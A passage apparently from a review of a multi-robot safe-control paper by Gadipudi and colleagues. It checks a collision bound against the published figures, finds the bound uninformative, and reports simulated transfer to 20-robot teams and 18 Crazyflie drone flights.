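The distance bound needs a limit on ν in every state that the robot visits. Training provides only an average error over the query states. To connect the two, Gadipudi and colleagues assume that the queries cover the visited states. A constant C limits how much more often the robots may visit any region than the queries sample it. The probability of a collision with a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

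C · (average of ν²) / (α · margin)²

The published figures for a team of five single integrators allow a rough check of the bound. The root-mean-square ν in the query states is 0.05 m/s and the measured C for obstacles is at most 0.83, so the bound is about 0.83 · 0.0025 / 0.225², or 4% per step. Summed over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, the bounds far exceed 100% and are uninformative, although the team collided in only 0.7% of episodes. Calculated from the training loss instead of the measured ν, the bound exceeds 100% for a single step.

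The statement that the training loss "certifies the safety of the filter-free policy" is therefore too strong for these policies, but the loss is still a good warning sign. Gadipudi and colleagues checked 75 trained policies, and every inequality they tested held. Among the 21 single-integrator policies, a lower loss went with fewer collisions, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Computing the loss doesn't require letting a robot drive without the filter, so it is a safer way to track progress than test runs.

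The bounds also assume that the robots and obstacles are circular, that the dynamics are known and that the robots start inside the safe set. Training requires a central filter with access to every robot's state and proposed action, so a team that learns on real robots needs that infrastructure even if the finished policy does not.

For double integrators, the bound has an additional term from the time between decisions. In a simulated worst case, a robot that approached sideways lost 0.08 to 0.10 m of clearance, almost all of the 0.1 m margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore measure the safety of double integrators by experiment. They also claim no guarantee for training with these dynamics, because braking may come too late for any permitted action to satisfy the condition.

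### Twenty robots and eighteen flights

Both the main transfer test and the flights use double integrators, so the evidence for their safety comes from measurements. Policies trained with three robots controlled teams of up to 20 without further training. No episode with up to eight robots had a collision. With random starts and goals, collisions occurred in less than 1% of episodes for teams of up to 16 robots and 3.3% for teams of 20, while over 99% of the robots reached their goals. When the robots crossed on a circle, collisions occurred only in teams of more than 12, and most of these collisions involved obstacles.

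The arena stayed the same size, so a team of 20 was nearly seven times as dense as the training team. This is a harder test than the DGPPO one, which kept density constant. Results were worse in some other settings. A single-integrator policy trained with five robots collided in 16.3% of episodes when run with 16 robots. A full-observation policy for three robots among eight obstacles, trained with only one seed, collided in 98% of episodes.

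In the hardware tests, Gadipudi and colleagues flew three or five Crazyflie drones at a fixed height, mostly among stacks of buckets. A motion-capture system tracked the drones, and a laptop ran the policy for each of them. The arena was a smaller copy of the simulated one, and the flights ran at half the simulation's pace, which together reduced the top speed from 2 m/s to less than 0.4 m/s.

In 17 of 18 flights, all drones reached their goals without contact. In these flights, the drones' centres stayed at least 0.18 m apart, and their propellers touch at 0.13 m. The buckets had a radius of 0.16 m, but the policy treated them as obstacles with a 0.30 m radius. In four flights, a drone's disc entered one of these enlarged obstacles, which would count as a collision in the simulation.

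In the remaining flight, the obstacles stood in a tight row and two drones met in the central opening. The policy moved their target positions closer together until they touched, so the policy caused the contact, not the drones' tracking error. One contact in 18 flights is compatible with a true contact rate between 0.1% and 27%.
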